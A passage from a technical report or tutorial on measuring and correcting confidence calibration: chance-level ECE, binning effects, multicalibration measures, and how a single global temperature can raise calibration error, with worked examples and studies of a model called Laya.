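| Warranties | 25 | 0.800 | 0.820 | +0.020 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.18 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.822 | 0.818 | −0.004 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.03 |

Pooled ECE is 0.004, lower than a perfectly calibrated model would score on average. Macro-ECE is 0.092, and the worst group, contracts, has an ECE of 0.122. The billing and contract errors are both much larger than chance would produce and have opposite signs, so no single temperature can reduce both.

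### The chance level

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite sample, because the number of right answers in each bin varies by chance and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. A simulation can estimate this chance level by keeping the model's confidences, marking each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, computing ECE, and repeating the process a few hundred times.

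With only two confidence levels, the average error of a perfectly calibrated model can also be calculated directly. Among n items at confidence c, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of √(n·c·(1−c)), and its average distance from the expected number is about 0.8 times that. For billing, this distance is 6.3 answers at 0.70 and 4.8 at 0.90, for a total of 11.1 answers out of 700, or 0.016. For warranties, the exact binomial calculation gives 2.08 answers out of 25, or 0.083. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error at least as large as the observed 0.100 in about 48% of samples of that size.

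More generally, if n items with confidences near c are spread evenly over B bins, the average chance ECE is roughly 0.8·√(c·(1−c)·B/n). It is therefore about five times as high for 25 items as for 700, and it doubles when the number of bins quadruples. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) used ten bins on answers from Laya and found 95th percentiles of chance ECE of 0.195 for a group of 25 and 0.052 for a group of 681.

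A small group may be badly calibrated even if its ECE is no larger than chance would produce. The approximate 95% interval for the signed gap in warranties runs from −0.14 to +0.18, so the group could be as overconfident as contracts. At an accuracy of 80%, estimating a signed gap to within 0.05 takes about 250 labels. With 25 labelled items, the evaluator can only collect more labels or merge the group with a similar one.

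Small groups also inflate macro-ECE because it gives them the same weight as large ones. In this example, a perfectly calibrated model would average a macro-ECE of 0.041, and two thirds of that would come from the 25 warranty questions. The chance level therefore has to be calculated separately for macro-ECE.

Sharma and colleagues divide each ECE by its average chance level, which they estimate from 200 simulated sets of labels. A perfectly calibrated model has a ratio of 1 on average, though it can reach about 1.5 by luck. With 500 items per question, the chance levels in their benchmark ranged from 0.002, where models were nearly certain of their answers, to 0.049, where they spread probability over several options. They therefore never compare raw ECE between questions.

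But the ratio measures the evidence for miscalibration, not its size. Jev, a commercial model in the same benchmark, had similar ratios on two questions, 1.9 for the urgency of phishing e-mails and 2.2 for the priority of support tickets. Its smoothed ECE, which uses no bins, was 0.004 for urgency and 0.081 for priority. Only the priority error is large enough to matter to most users, so a report should give both the error and the ratio.

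### Errors inside a bin

ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.82 and 90% of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.88 and 80% of them are right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.85 raises ECE to 0.08.

Equal-width bins can leave some bins nearly empty. Equal-mass bins hold the same number of items, but where items are sparse a bin may cover a wide range of confidence. Khan and Misri computed the macro-ECE of Laya's original confidences under five binning rules. The values ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 and rose with the number of equal-width bins. Two corrected versions had lower macro-ECE under every rule and always ranked in the same order. Comparisons that hold under several rules are more trustworthy than any single value, and ECEs from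 studies with different rules are not directly comparable.

If noise is set aside, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove this for any model and any set of bins in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. ECE averages the gaps within each bin before taking the absolute value, so gaps of opposite sign cancel. The true error averages the absolute gaps, so it is always at least as large.

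Binned error can be far lower than the true error. Kumar and colleagues show that for any bins and any model whose output varies continuously over the whole range, there is a data distribution on which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the model's output is far too high for half the items and far too low for the rest.

This matters particularly for temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which can return a different confidence for almost every item. An evaluator rarely has enough items at exactly 0.8371 to measure accuracy there, and must group them with items at nearby confidences. A correction with only a few possible outputs avoids this problem because many items share each value. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a method that rounds the scaled confidences to a small set of values.

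"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" tested how much calibration error is missed by binning, using an image classifier that was 64.3% accurate on ImageNet. It used 20,000 images to fit Platt scaling, 5,000 to choose equal-mass bins and 25,000 to measure calibration error, defined as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and higher with finer bins. The paper estimated that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. On CIFAR-10, the measured error also rose with the number of bins.

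Adding bins can reveal hidden error, but it also raises the chance level. In a group of a few hundred items, a higher ECE under finer bins may come from noise instead, and the only way to tell is to compare the ECE with the chance level for each set of bins. Kumar and colleagues also recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected noise from each bin. The number of items it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than proportionally.

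Real datasets contain outcomes but not the true probabilities behind them, so nobody can directly check how far an estimate of calibration is off. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) studies how sample size affects these estimates, using short template-generated texts whose exact class probabilities are known.

### A measure of discrimination

Even a correct ECE does not measure discrimination, which is how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The earlier spam filter had an ECE of zero because it gave every e-mail the base rate. Measuring ECE by group has the same problem, since a model can score zero in every group by giving everyone their group's base rate.

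In the customer example, replacing every billing confidence with 0.869 and every contract confidence with 0.705 would bring both groups' ECEs to zero. But billing answers originally given 0.90 confidence were right 95% of the time, and those given 0.70 were right only 76% of the time. After the replacement, both would have the same confidence.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, shows the loss. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Among the billing answers, AUC falls from 0.70 with the original confidences to 0.50, no better than chance, after the replacement. Log loss and the Brier score would also reflect some of the lost information, because both include refinement loss.

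A poorly calibrated model can still discriminate well between its correct and incorrect answers. Jev was underconfident on every question in the part of TypedBench that tests calibration, but Sharma and colleagues found that on each question its confidences ranked its own errors at least as well as any other model's did. Rescaling the confidences may be enough to correct such a model. But if a model's confidences are calibrated but uninformative, no increasing map can improve their ranking.

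### Measures for many groups

With hundreds of groups, a table of ECEs is long and most of its rows are noisy. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a single number that uses no bins. For each group:

1. Sort the items by confidence.
2. Find the range of confidence over which the number of right answers differs most, in total, from the sum of the confidences. Dividing this difference by the number of items gives the group's cumulative error.
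3. Divide the cumulative error by σ = (1/n)·√(Σ p·(1−p)), where p is each item's confidence. This is the standard deviation of the group's accuracy if its confidences are perfectly calibrated.

The overall measure is the largest of these ratios. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, use it under the name multicalibration error, or MCE, to evaluate a method for correcting many groups at once. (Kumar and colleagues use the same initials for marginal calibration error, which is something else.)

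In the customer example, with errors and standard deviations given as numbers of answers, the calculation is:

| | Largest cumulative error | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 38 | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Contracts | 33.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Warranties | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| All | 4 | 11.8 | 0.3 |

The MCE is 5.5 and comes from contracts. For one perfectly calibrated group, the ratio averages at most about 1.6. The largest of many ratios will be higher by luck, so the evaluator should also simulate how large the maximum would be by chance.

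Tax and colleagues recommend using the cumulative error to judge whether miscalibration is large and the ratio to judge whether there is evidence of it. In their example, two models both have a cumulative error of 0.05, which is 20 standard deviations for one model but only 2 for the other. The second result could be due to chance.

Guy and colleagues show why the standardisation is necessary. They predicted whether each of 134,094 Californian households had a tablet computer, and formed subgroups of as few as ten households by repeatedly splitting the data on randomly chosen variables. They applied isotonic regression, which adjusts each prediction using only its score, and compared three measures on the test data. The middle row below is the standardised measure multiplied by σ for the whole population, to put it on the same scale as the cumulative error.

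| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative error, all households | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Worst subgroup, standardised | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Worst subgroup, not standardised | 0.407 | 0.535 |

Without standardisation, the measure rose even though calibration had greatly improved. The subgroups were so small that chance produced large errors, and the measure's values were only two to three times the average for a perfectly calibrated model in the same subgroups. The standardised measure fell but remained more than four times the error for all households. This pattern is expected when a score-only map corrects the pooled error but leaves differences between groups.

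The standardisation favours large groups. In the customer example, the 25 warranty questions would need a cumulative error of about 0.41 to score higher than contracts. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure highlights small groups only once the large ones are fairly well calibrated. Errors that change sign between neighbouring confidence levels can also cancel in a cumulative sum, as in warranties, where the cumulative error is 0.06 but the ECE is 0.10. It is therefore best to report MCE alongside the ECE of the worst group, rather than in place of it.

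Error is harder to summarise when groups overlap. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) measure calibration error as a distance, the smallest average change in a model's confidences that would make them calibrated. They ask how to extend this measure to multicalibration, which means calibration within every one of a chosen set of possibly overlapping groups.

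One option is to measure each group's distance from calibration, weight it by the group's share of the items and take the largest value. Derhake and colleagues prove that this value can be very low even when every model with half the error has very different confidences from the original model. When two groups overlap, the small change that would calibrate one may conflict with the small change that would calibrate the other.

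Another option is to measure the distance to the nearest model that is calibrated in all the groups at once. This distance reflects such conflicts, but in some cases no finite sample can estimate it. The proof uses three equally common kinds of item, A, B and C, and a model that gives all of them a probability of 0.5. One group contains A and B, and the other contains B and C.

- If the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, both groups average 0.5. The model is calibrated in each, and the distance is zero.
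- If the true probability for C is 0.801 instead, the second group averages 0.5005. A model that gives one shared value to each group would have to give B both 0.5 and 0.5005. The only model calibrated in both groups is now the one that gives every item its true probability, and the distance jumps to just over 0.3.

The change in C can be as small as one likes, so no sample size is always large enough to detect it.

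Their solution is to treat every combination of groups as a separate group. In the example, A, B and C become separate groups, and the distance is about 0.3 in both cases. For groups that don't overlap, the measure is the average of the group distances, weighted by size. An evaluator who has grouped questions by topic and by language should also tabulate each combination, such as German contract questions and French contract questions. This is feasible only with a few groups, since ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,023 combinations, many of which may hold almost no items.

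### Variation without named groups

All these measures require someone to name the groups or the variables that define them. Grouping loss, the variation in true probability among items with the same score, exists whether or not anyone has named a group that explains it. The method in *Beyond calibration* estimates a lower bound on it by searching for the groups automatically:

1. Sort the items into confidence bins.
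2. In each bin, use part of the data to fit a decision tree that predicts the outcome from the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. The leaves of the tree divide the bin into regions.
3. On the rest of the data, measure the accuracy in each region and the variance of these accuracies around the accuracy of the bin.
4. Subtract the variance that would arise from sampling noise and the variance that comes from putting different confidences in the same bin.

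If a bin splits into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The subtraction in the last step is essential because noise alone can produce a larger variance. If 50 items all have a true probability of 0.8 and the tree divides them into five regions of ten, the expected variance between regions is 0.0128. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the uncorrected estimate was much too high, but the corrected estimate came close to the true value when the regions were small enough, at about a dozen items each.

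The result is a lower bound because some variation remains inside each region. A high value is evidence of a problem, but a low value doesn't rule one out, because the tree may have found the wrong regions. The method also needs the network's internal activations, or some other numerical description of the items, which users of a hosted model may not have.

*Beyond calibration* applied the estimator to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. It tested them on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images that show 200 of the ImageNet classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and isotonic recalibration did not reduce it. After recalibration, the points for the ConvNeXt Tiny network lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. But when the tree divided each bin into two halves, the network was strongly overconfident in one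 and underconfident in the other. On visual inspection, the images in the two halves seemed to differ in their type of rendition and in how realistic they were.

On ordinary ImageNet images, the same networks had little or no detectable grouping loss. The same contrast appeared in BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a question from Yahoo Answers belongs to a given topic. It had no detectable grouping loss on the five topics in its training data, but on five new topics the loss was clear both before and after recalibration. An evaluator who tests only on data like the training data may therefore miss most of the variation that appears in use.

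## How one global temperature can raise calibration error

The best temperature never raises log loss on the calibration set, because the search includes T = 1, which leaves the confidences unchanged. ECE can still rise on that set because it weights errors differently. A wrong answer adds 4.61 to the total log loss at a confidence of 0.99 but only 1.20 at 0.70. ECE counts all items equally, so a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy adds the same amount at any confidence.

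One global temperature usually lowers calibration error. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) report that temperature scaling reduced pooled ECE for all 26 combinations of network and image dataset. Calibration error can rise on the calibration set only if the set contains items that need very different temperatures.

### A two-group example

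Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions. It gives 700 answers a confidence of 0.70 and gets 75% of them right. It gives the other 300 a confidence of 0.99 and gets 80% of them right. The temperature with the lowest log loss is 2.41.

| | Answers at 0.70 | Answers at 0.99 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.765 |
| Confidence after scaling | 0.587 | 0.870 | 0.672 |
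| Signed gap before | −0.050 | +0.190 | +0.022 |
| Signed gap after | −0.163 | +0.070 | −0.093 |
| Log loss before | 0.569 | 0.929 | 0.677 |
| Log loss after | 0.621 | 0.520 | 0.590 |
| Best temperature for this group alone | 0.77 | 3.31 | |

Log loss falls from 0.677 to 0.590, while ECE rises from 0.092 to 0.135. The fall in log loss comes from the 60 wrong answers at 0.99, which in effect set the temperature for the other 940. Lowering their confidence to 0.87 cuts the loss on each from 4.61 to 2.04, a total reduction of 154. The same temperature raises the total loss by 31 on the 240 right answers at 0.99 and by 37 on the 700 answers at 0.70. The net reduction is 86, or 0.086 per item.

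ECE rises because confidence moves 0.11 further from accuracy on the 700 answers, which outweighs the 0.12 improvement on the smaller group of 300. The Brier score also gets worse, from 0.192 to 0.199, so the rise in ECE is not merely an effect of binning.

Temperature scaling can raise ECE even when both groups are overconfident, as they would be if only 69% of the answers at 0.70 were right. The best temperature would then be 2.67, and ECE would still rise from 0.064 to 0.092, because that temperature would lower the confidence of the answers at 0.70 by much more than the slight correction they need.

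### Choosing the temperature by another rule

Log loss is the usual objective, but not the only possible one. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set. One could also minimise the Brier score, or ECE itself. In the two-group example these rules give very different temperatures:

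| Rule | T | 0.70 becomes | 0.99 becomes | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ECE | 0.77 | 0.750 | 0.997 | 0.059 | 0.752 |
| Lowest Brier score | 0.80 | 0.742 | 0.997 | 0.064 | 0.739 |
| No correction | 1 | 0.700 | 0.990 | 0.092 | 0.677 |
| Mean confidence equals accuracy | 1.18 | 0.673 | 0.980 | 0.108 | 0.644 |
| Lowest log loss | 2.41 | 0.587 | 0.870 | 0.135 | 0.590 |
| A temperature for each group | 0.77 and 3.31 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.544 |

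Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, but no single temperature can produce the true probabilities here, so minimizing each one gives a different temperature. The Brier score leads to sharper confidences because, as *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) notes, it puts less emphasis on a few large errors.

A lower ECE isn't necessarily the better compromise. The temperature that minimises ECE raises confidence in the most overconfident answers from 0.99 to 0.997, although a fifth of them are wrong. Someone who acts automatically on every answer above 0.95 would be safer with a temperature of 2.41, which puts none of these answers above that threshold. But 2.41 is worse than no correction for someone who needs the typical confidence to be about right.

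Clarté and colleagues' rule also raises ECE in the example, though by less. In their eight comparisons on real image classifiers, the two ways of choosing T gave ECEs within half a percentage point. For one network on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with log loss and to 4.8% with mean matching. Their rule did clearly better only in a synthetic setting.

Guo, Tao and colleagues fitted a single temperature for two ImageNet networks with several objectives, including a smoothed version of ECE. The smoothed objective gave a lower ECE than log loss for a vision transformer (3.10% against 3.73%) but a higher one for a ResNet-50 (3.16% against 2.04%). Changing the objective therefore doesn't reliably make up for having only one parameter.

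Adding parameters does not remove the conflict between log loss and calibration either. Guo, Tao and colleagues trained a small network that chooses a temperature for each item from the gap between its two largest logits. When they trained it on log loss, ECE began to rise after epoch 30. By epoch 80, log loss was 15% lower and ECE was 8% higher. They prove that adjusting the temperature over one range of logit gaps can lower log loss while worsening calibration on a smooth measure. This happens when the adjustment sharpens underconfident and overconfident items together and the gain on the underconfident ones is large enough. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

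Theory also gives a reason to expect the two to agree eventually. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that if no well-behaved adjustment of a model's outputs can lower log loss by much, then the model's smooth calibration error is small. Temperature changes are only a small part of this broad family of adjustments, so choosing the best temperature doesn't guarantee a small error. In the example, the best temperature gives a log loss of 0.590, but separate corrections at 0.70 and 0.99 would lower it to 0.544. This possible improvement shows that the model is still miscalibrated after the temperature correction.

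### Where a shift is enough, and where it is not

Platt scaling removes all the calibration error in the two-group example. For answers at 0.70 confidence, the logit is 0.85 and the correct logit is 1.10. For those at 0.99, the logit is 4.60 and the correct logit is 1.39. A line with slope a = 0.077 and intercept b = 1.03 passes through both points. It maps 0.70 to 0.75 and 0.99 to 0.80, which brings ECE to zero and log loss to 0.544.

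This works only if the input is the confidence in the chosen answer. Suppose the practitioner instead fits Platt scaling to the probability of one fixed option, and the model chooses each option equally often with the same confidences and accuracies. Every point at a logit of 4.60 has a mirror image at −4.60. This symmetry makes the best shift zero, so Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling with the same temperature of 2.41.

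Platt scaling can also fail to calibrate every group when there is a third group. If we add 300 answers on another topic, also at 0.70, and only 50% of them are right, the pooled accuracy at 0.70 becomes 67.5%. Platt scaling moves every answer at 0.70 to 0.675 and those at 0.99 to 0.80, so pooled ECE is again zero. But the original 700 answers are now underconfident by 0.075, and the 300 new ones are overconfident by 0.175. Because both groups have the same score, no correction based only on the score can fix both.

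### The Laya study

Khan and Misri observed the same rise in ECE with a real model, the released English version of Laya. They tested it on 1,065 items from seven test sets, including support tickets, hardware fault reports, expressions of sentiment and messages in twelve languages. They grouped the items by question type and number of options.

They fitted temperatures to the probabilities Laya publishes, so a T of 1 means no further change. The last two columns show each group's original ECE and its ECE after correction with its own temperature. They scored the corrections by cross-fitting, which splits the items into five parts, fits the correction on four and applies it to the fifth, repeating this for each part.

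| Group | Items | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Best T (95% interval) | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.687 | 0.633 | −0.054 | 0.75 (0.64–0.82) | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| 12 options | 270 | 0.722 | 0.947 | +0.225 | 4.20 (3.59–4.54) | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Rating scales | 89 | 0.584 | 0.667 | +0.083 | 1.03 (0.75–1.41) | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.960 | 0.843 | −0.117 | 0.47 (0.20–0.88) | 0.154 | 0.068 |

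Before any correction, pooled ECE was 0.073 and macro-ECE was 0.143, almost twice as high. Only the two larger groups had errors above the 95th percentile of what chance would produce. As in the two-group example, one has many moderately confident answers that need a little sharpening, and the other has fewer, very confident answers that need a lot of softening.

The best global temperature was 2.43. The next table compares its effect with that of separate corrections for each group. Log loss and the Brier score here compare the model's confidence with whether its top answer is right. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin.

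| Correction | Pooled ECE | Macro-ECE | Macro-ECE, mean of 10 random splits | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.694 | 0.184 |
| One global temperature | 0.173 | 0.210 | 0.205 | 0.660 | 0.219 |
| Temperature per group | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.508 | 0.169 |
| Platt scaling per group | 0.036 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.534 | 0.170 |
| Histogram binning per group | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.076 | 0.520 | 0.171 |
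| Isotonic regression per group | 0.051 | 0.108 | 0.074 | 0.570 | 0.173 |

The global temperature lowered log loss but more than doubled pooled ECE and raised macro-ECE by about half. The Brier score also rose, as in the example. Someone who checked only log loss would have concluded that the correction worked.

Fitting a separate temperature for each group halved macro-ECE, to 0.073. The improvement of 0.069 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.085) is unlikely to be due to chance. But it was uneven across groups, and the largest group hardly changed. About 60% of the improvement came from the 12-option questions and nearly a third from the 25 yes-or-no questions, whose original error was within the range expected by chance.

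Much of the conflict between the groups came from Laya's own settings. The released model divides its logits by a stored temperature that depends on the group. For questions with 11 or more options, the stored value is 0.1006, which Laya's software raises to its minimum of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 still doubles the logits, although this group needs softening. For three to five options, the applied value is 1.76. Multiplying these values by Khan and Misri's corrections of 4.20 for 12 options and 0.75 for three to five gives total temperatures of 2.10 and 1.33. The totals are much closer together than the corrections, so one temperature on the raw logits might have done far less damage. Khan and Misri could not test this because they had logged only the published probabilities.

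Even a group with its own temperature can contain errors in opposite directions. Among the questions with three to five options, the signed gap ranged from −0.22 for Japanese messages to +0.15 for Arabic ones.

### How many labels a separate correction needs

Khan and Misri repeated the cross-fitting with a limit on the number of labelled items per group. Separate temperatures lowered macro-ECE to 0.089 with a limit of 10, and only to 0.078 with a limit of 320. To get below 0.093, which is 65% of the original value, Platt scaling needed 20 items per group, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80.

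Platt scaling had a lower ECE than the temperature from 40 items per group upward, reaching 0.046 at the highest limit. Its advantage was largest for the 12-option questions, with an ECE of 0.029 against 0.068, and for the rating scales, with 0.064 against 0.128. Khan and Misri did not test why. One likely reason is that Platt scaling includes a shift, which a temperature lacks. Of the 12-option answers that Laya gave a confidence of at least 0.99, 82.1% were right, and the temperature brought their mean confidence close to that, to 0.830. Because a temperature is a single parameter, one that fits these answers cannot be adjusted separately for the rest of the group.

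The more flexible methods also had much lower error on the items used to fit them than on other items. Khan and Misri found that histogram binning and isotonic regression both had a macro-ECE of zero on the fitting items. In the first random split, isotonic regression's macro-ECE rose to 0.108 on items it had not seen, while the temperature's error was nearly the same on both sets. Platt scaling had a numerical problem in one group whose confidences were nearly all 1. An ordinary Newton search there raised the slope to almost 80,000, and macro-ECE was 0.139. Limiting the size of each step fixed this.

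These label counts apply only if new items resemble the labelled ones. Khan and Misri also fitted the group temperatures on six of the seven test sets and applied them to the seventh, repeating this for each set. Macro-ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 for random splits. ECE fell on five sets but rose on the multilingual messages, from 0.058 to 0.092, and on the urgency ratings, from 0.143 to 0.156. Separate temperatures lowered macro-ECE for 31 of 33 versions of Laya with random splits, but for only 21 with a whole set held out.

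### What the correction changes in use

Many systems accept answers with confidence above a cut-off and send the rest to a person. Khan and Misri looked for the lowest cut-off that kept wrong answers to no more than 10% of those accepted, and tested it on other items.

| Gate | Questions answered | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original confidences | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One cut-off, after a temperature per group | 46.3% | 10.5% |
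| One cut-off per group, original confidences | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Wrong answers to 12-option questions originally have confidences near the top of the scale. A single cut-off high enough to exclude most of them also excludes nearly all other answers. Separate temperatures lower the confidence of those wrong answers and raise the confidence of answers to questions with three to five options, so one cut-off can admit many more questions.

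Giving each group its own cut-off achieves nearly the same result as giving each its own temperature, without changing any confidence. A group's temperature hardly alters the order of answers within that group. It changes how the groups compare with each other, and moving each group's cut-off has almost the same effect. Most of the benefit for a gate therefore comes from treating the groups separately. Separate temperatures are still necessary if anyone reads a confidence as a probability.

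The error rate exceeded the 10% target in all ten random splits with the single cut-off after correction, and in six with separate cut-offs. Among the 12-option answers that passed, 15% were wrong with the single cut-off and 12% with separate cut-offs.

### How far the Laya result extends

The direction of the result is convincing for this model and these items, but the evidence is narrow. A language model wrote every item to match a chosen label, and a second pass of the same model labelled the item without access to that label. Khan and Misri dropped the items where the two labels differed. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with a language model on synthetic text. An independent model's labels matched 94% to 99% of the labels, depending on the test set. On the 1,028 items where they matched, separate temperatures still cut macro-ECE from 0.138 to 0.070, so disputed labels don't explain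 the improvement.

The value of 4.20 is less certain. The logged probabilities have only four decimals, and 99% of the 12-option items have at least one option recorded as exactly zero. Temperature scaling uses the logarithm of each probability, so Khan and Misri had to replace the zeros with a small number. The best temperature was 4.20 with 10⁻⁹, 2.84 with 10⁻⁶, and 2.25 with half the rounding step. Macro-ECE after the correction hardly changed, but the global temperature of 2.43 and the exact size of the rise to 0.173 probably also depend on which number replaces the zeros.

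The conflict was also unusual among versions of Laya. Thirty of the 33 needed a temperature between 0.8 and 1.25 for their 12-option questions. Most are retrained variants of one recipe, so they are weak evidence of how often other models have this problem.

### Conflicts that a lower pooled ECE hides

When conflicting groups share confidence bins, as in the chemistry and history example, pooled ECE can fall while some groups become worse calibrated. In Laya, the 12-option answers mostly had confidence above 0.8, so they were largely in different bins from the less confident answers with fewer options.

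Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, found this in a family of Chinese models that choose between listed options. For their smallest decision-only model, with 0.8 billion parameters, they fitted a temperature of 1.108 on 1,993 validation items and tested it on a benchmark of 307,900 decisions:

| | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medicine | 0.17% | 1.13% |
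| Law | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Finance | 1.50% | 3.06% |
| All decisions pooled | 1.07% | 0.28% |

Pooled ECE fell by almost three quarters after scaling, but the mean of the four domain ECEs fell only from 2.60% to 2.48%. Before scaling, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general decisions and had no average error on medical ones. Afterwards, it was overconfident by 1.4 points on general decisions, but underconfident by 1.1 on medical and 2.0 on financial ones. The pooled ECE was low because these opposite errors cancelled inside the shared bins. The log loss fell only from 0.4323 to 0.4312.

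The temperature lowered pooled ECE for all six models in the family, but it raised ECE in at least one domain for five of them. These increases are real but small, and a user who can tolerate an error of three points might reasonably accept them.

A single temperature works well when all the items need a similar one. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, studied a version of Laya trained for workflow decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice or hold it. Accuracy exceeded confidence in every bin that contained decisions. A temperature of 0.469, fitted on 1,000 decisions, cut ECE on another 1,000 from 0.204 to 0.037. Here too the stored temperatures contributed to the error, by lowering confidences that were already too low.

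### A temperature fitted on other data

ECE can also fall on the data used to choose a correction and rise somewhere else. Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-karar*, describes a small Turkish model that answers questions with fixed options. Its first scored version used one temperature for each of three question types, with values from 1.05 to 1.40. They lowered calibration error from 0.051 to 0.034 on 255 customer-support questions used in development. On 2,311 other support questions, which put four questions the model had never trained on, they raised it from 0.027 to 0.045. (These are values of smoothed ECE, not binned ECE.)

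Teke's likely explanation is that the temperatures came from validation data on which the model was mildly overconfident, so they overcorrected on questions where its confidence level was different. Using a separate temperature for each question type did not prevent this.

The released version used one global temperature of 1.26, which lowered calibration error on the development questions from 0.050 to 0.038 but raised it on the 2,311 questions from 0.036 to 0.064. By then the model had trained on those four questions, and the validation data for the temperature also included them, so unfamiliar questions cannot fully explain the increase. The validation data mixed many tasks, so there may have been a conflict between groups, with the support questions needing a different temperature from the rest.

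Sampling noise could also explain the two rises, for which Teke gives no intervals. With 2,311 questions, the accuracy alone is uncertain by about 0.02 in each direction, which is about the size of the first version's rise of 0.018. The uncertainty is larger if errors tend to cluster among questions about the same text. A third version also showed a rise, but Teke tested all three on the same questions, so the results are not independent.

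### Telling the causes apart

The first check is to compute ECE on the calibration set before and after the correction. If ECE rises there, a change in the data cannot be the cause. The next step is to fit a separate temperature to each group and each range of confidence, with an interval for each temperature. Laya's two large groups had intervals of 0.64–0.82 and 3.59–4.54, so no single temperature suits both.

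To see how much the choice of log loss contributes, a practitioner can refit the single temperature with the Brier score or by matching mean confidence to accuracy. In the two-group example, switching to the Brier score changes the best temperature from 2.41 to 0.80. A change that large means a few confident errors largely determine the log-loss fit. The new temperature is not necessarily right, since 0.80 leaves the answers at 0.99 as overconfident as before.

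If ECE falls on the calibration set but rises on new data, the likely causes are a change in the data and sampling noise. Resampling the new items many times, with each item's confidences before and after the correction kept together, gives an interval for the change in ECE. If the interval excludes zero, noise is an unlikely explanation, and comparing the two datasets' group mixes and signed gaps can show what differs.

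Sampling noise inflates ECE most in small groups. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested several versions of Laya on requests to a digital assistant, with five options each. One temperature cut the multilingual version's ECE in Portuguese from 0.110 to 0.045, but questions about dates and times still had an ECE of 0.312, the highest among kinds of request with at least 30 items. Brom and Weigang attribute part of this difference to the upward bias of ECE in small groups. For 30 items spread evenly over ten bins near a confidence of 0.7, noise alone produces an average ECE of about 0.2.

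## Correcting errors that vary with confidence

Separate fits sometimes show that the best temperature changes with confidence but hardly differs between groups. The correction can then keep confidence as its only input, but it needs a more flexible shape than temperature or Platt scaling, which both fit a straight line in logit coordinates.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the confidence scale into bins and replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy on the calibration set. Its parameters are the bin edges and one output per bin. It can fit almost any calibration curve, including one where accuracy falls as confidence rises.

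Each output depends only on the labels in its own bin. Measuring a bin's accuracy to within 0.05 takes about 250 labels, the same as for a group, so ten bins need about 2,500. With fewer labels, chance can put neighbouring bins in the wrong order. If two bins have true rates of 0.80 and 0.85 and 50 labels each, the 0.80 bin has about a one in five chance of getting the higher output. All items in a bin get the same output, and the output jumps at the edges, so confidences of 0.799 and 0.801 may become 0.71 and 0.84.

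Equal-width bins can be empty. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, gives an empty bin the overall frequency of positives. If 40% of the calibration items are positive, a new item with a probability of 0.15 that falls in an empty bin would get 0.40, even if the bins on either side output 0.08 and 0.22.

Equal-mass bins avoid this but can be too wide. Suppose a model correctly gives 3% of items a probability of 0.95, another 7% a probability of 0.10, and the rest less. With ten bins, the top tenth of items all get an output of about 0.36, so the corrected model no longer predicts a positive for any item.

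### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data, on the condition that the output never falls as confidence rises. Among all such maps, it finds the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. The usual procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the items by confidence and make each one a block, with a value of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
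2. Where a block has a higher value than the next, merge them and give the new block the mean of its outcomes.
3. If the new block's value is now lower than that of the block before it, merge those too. Continue until no block has a higher value than the next.

With ten answers, the steps are:

| Confidence | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
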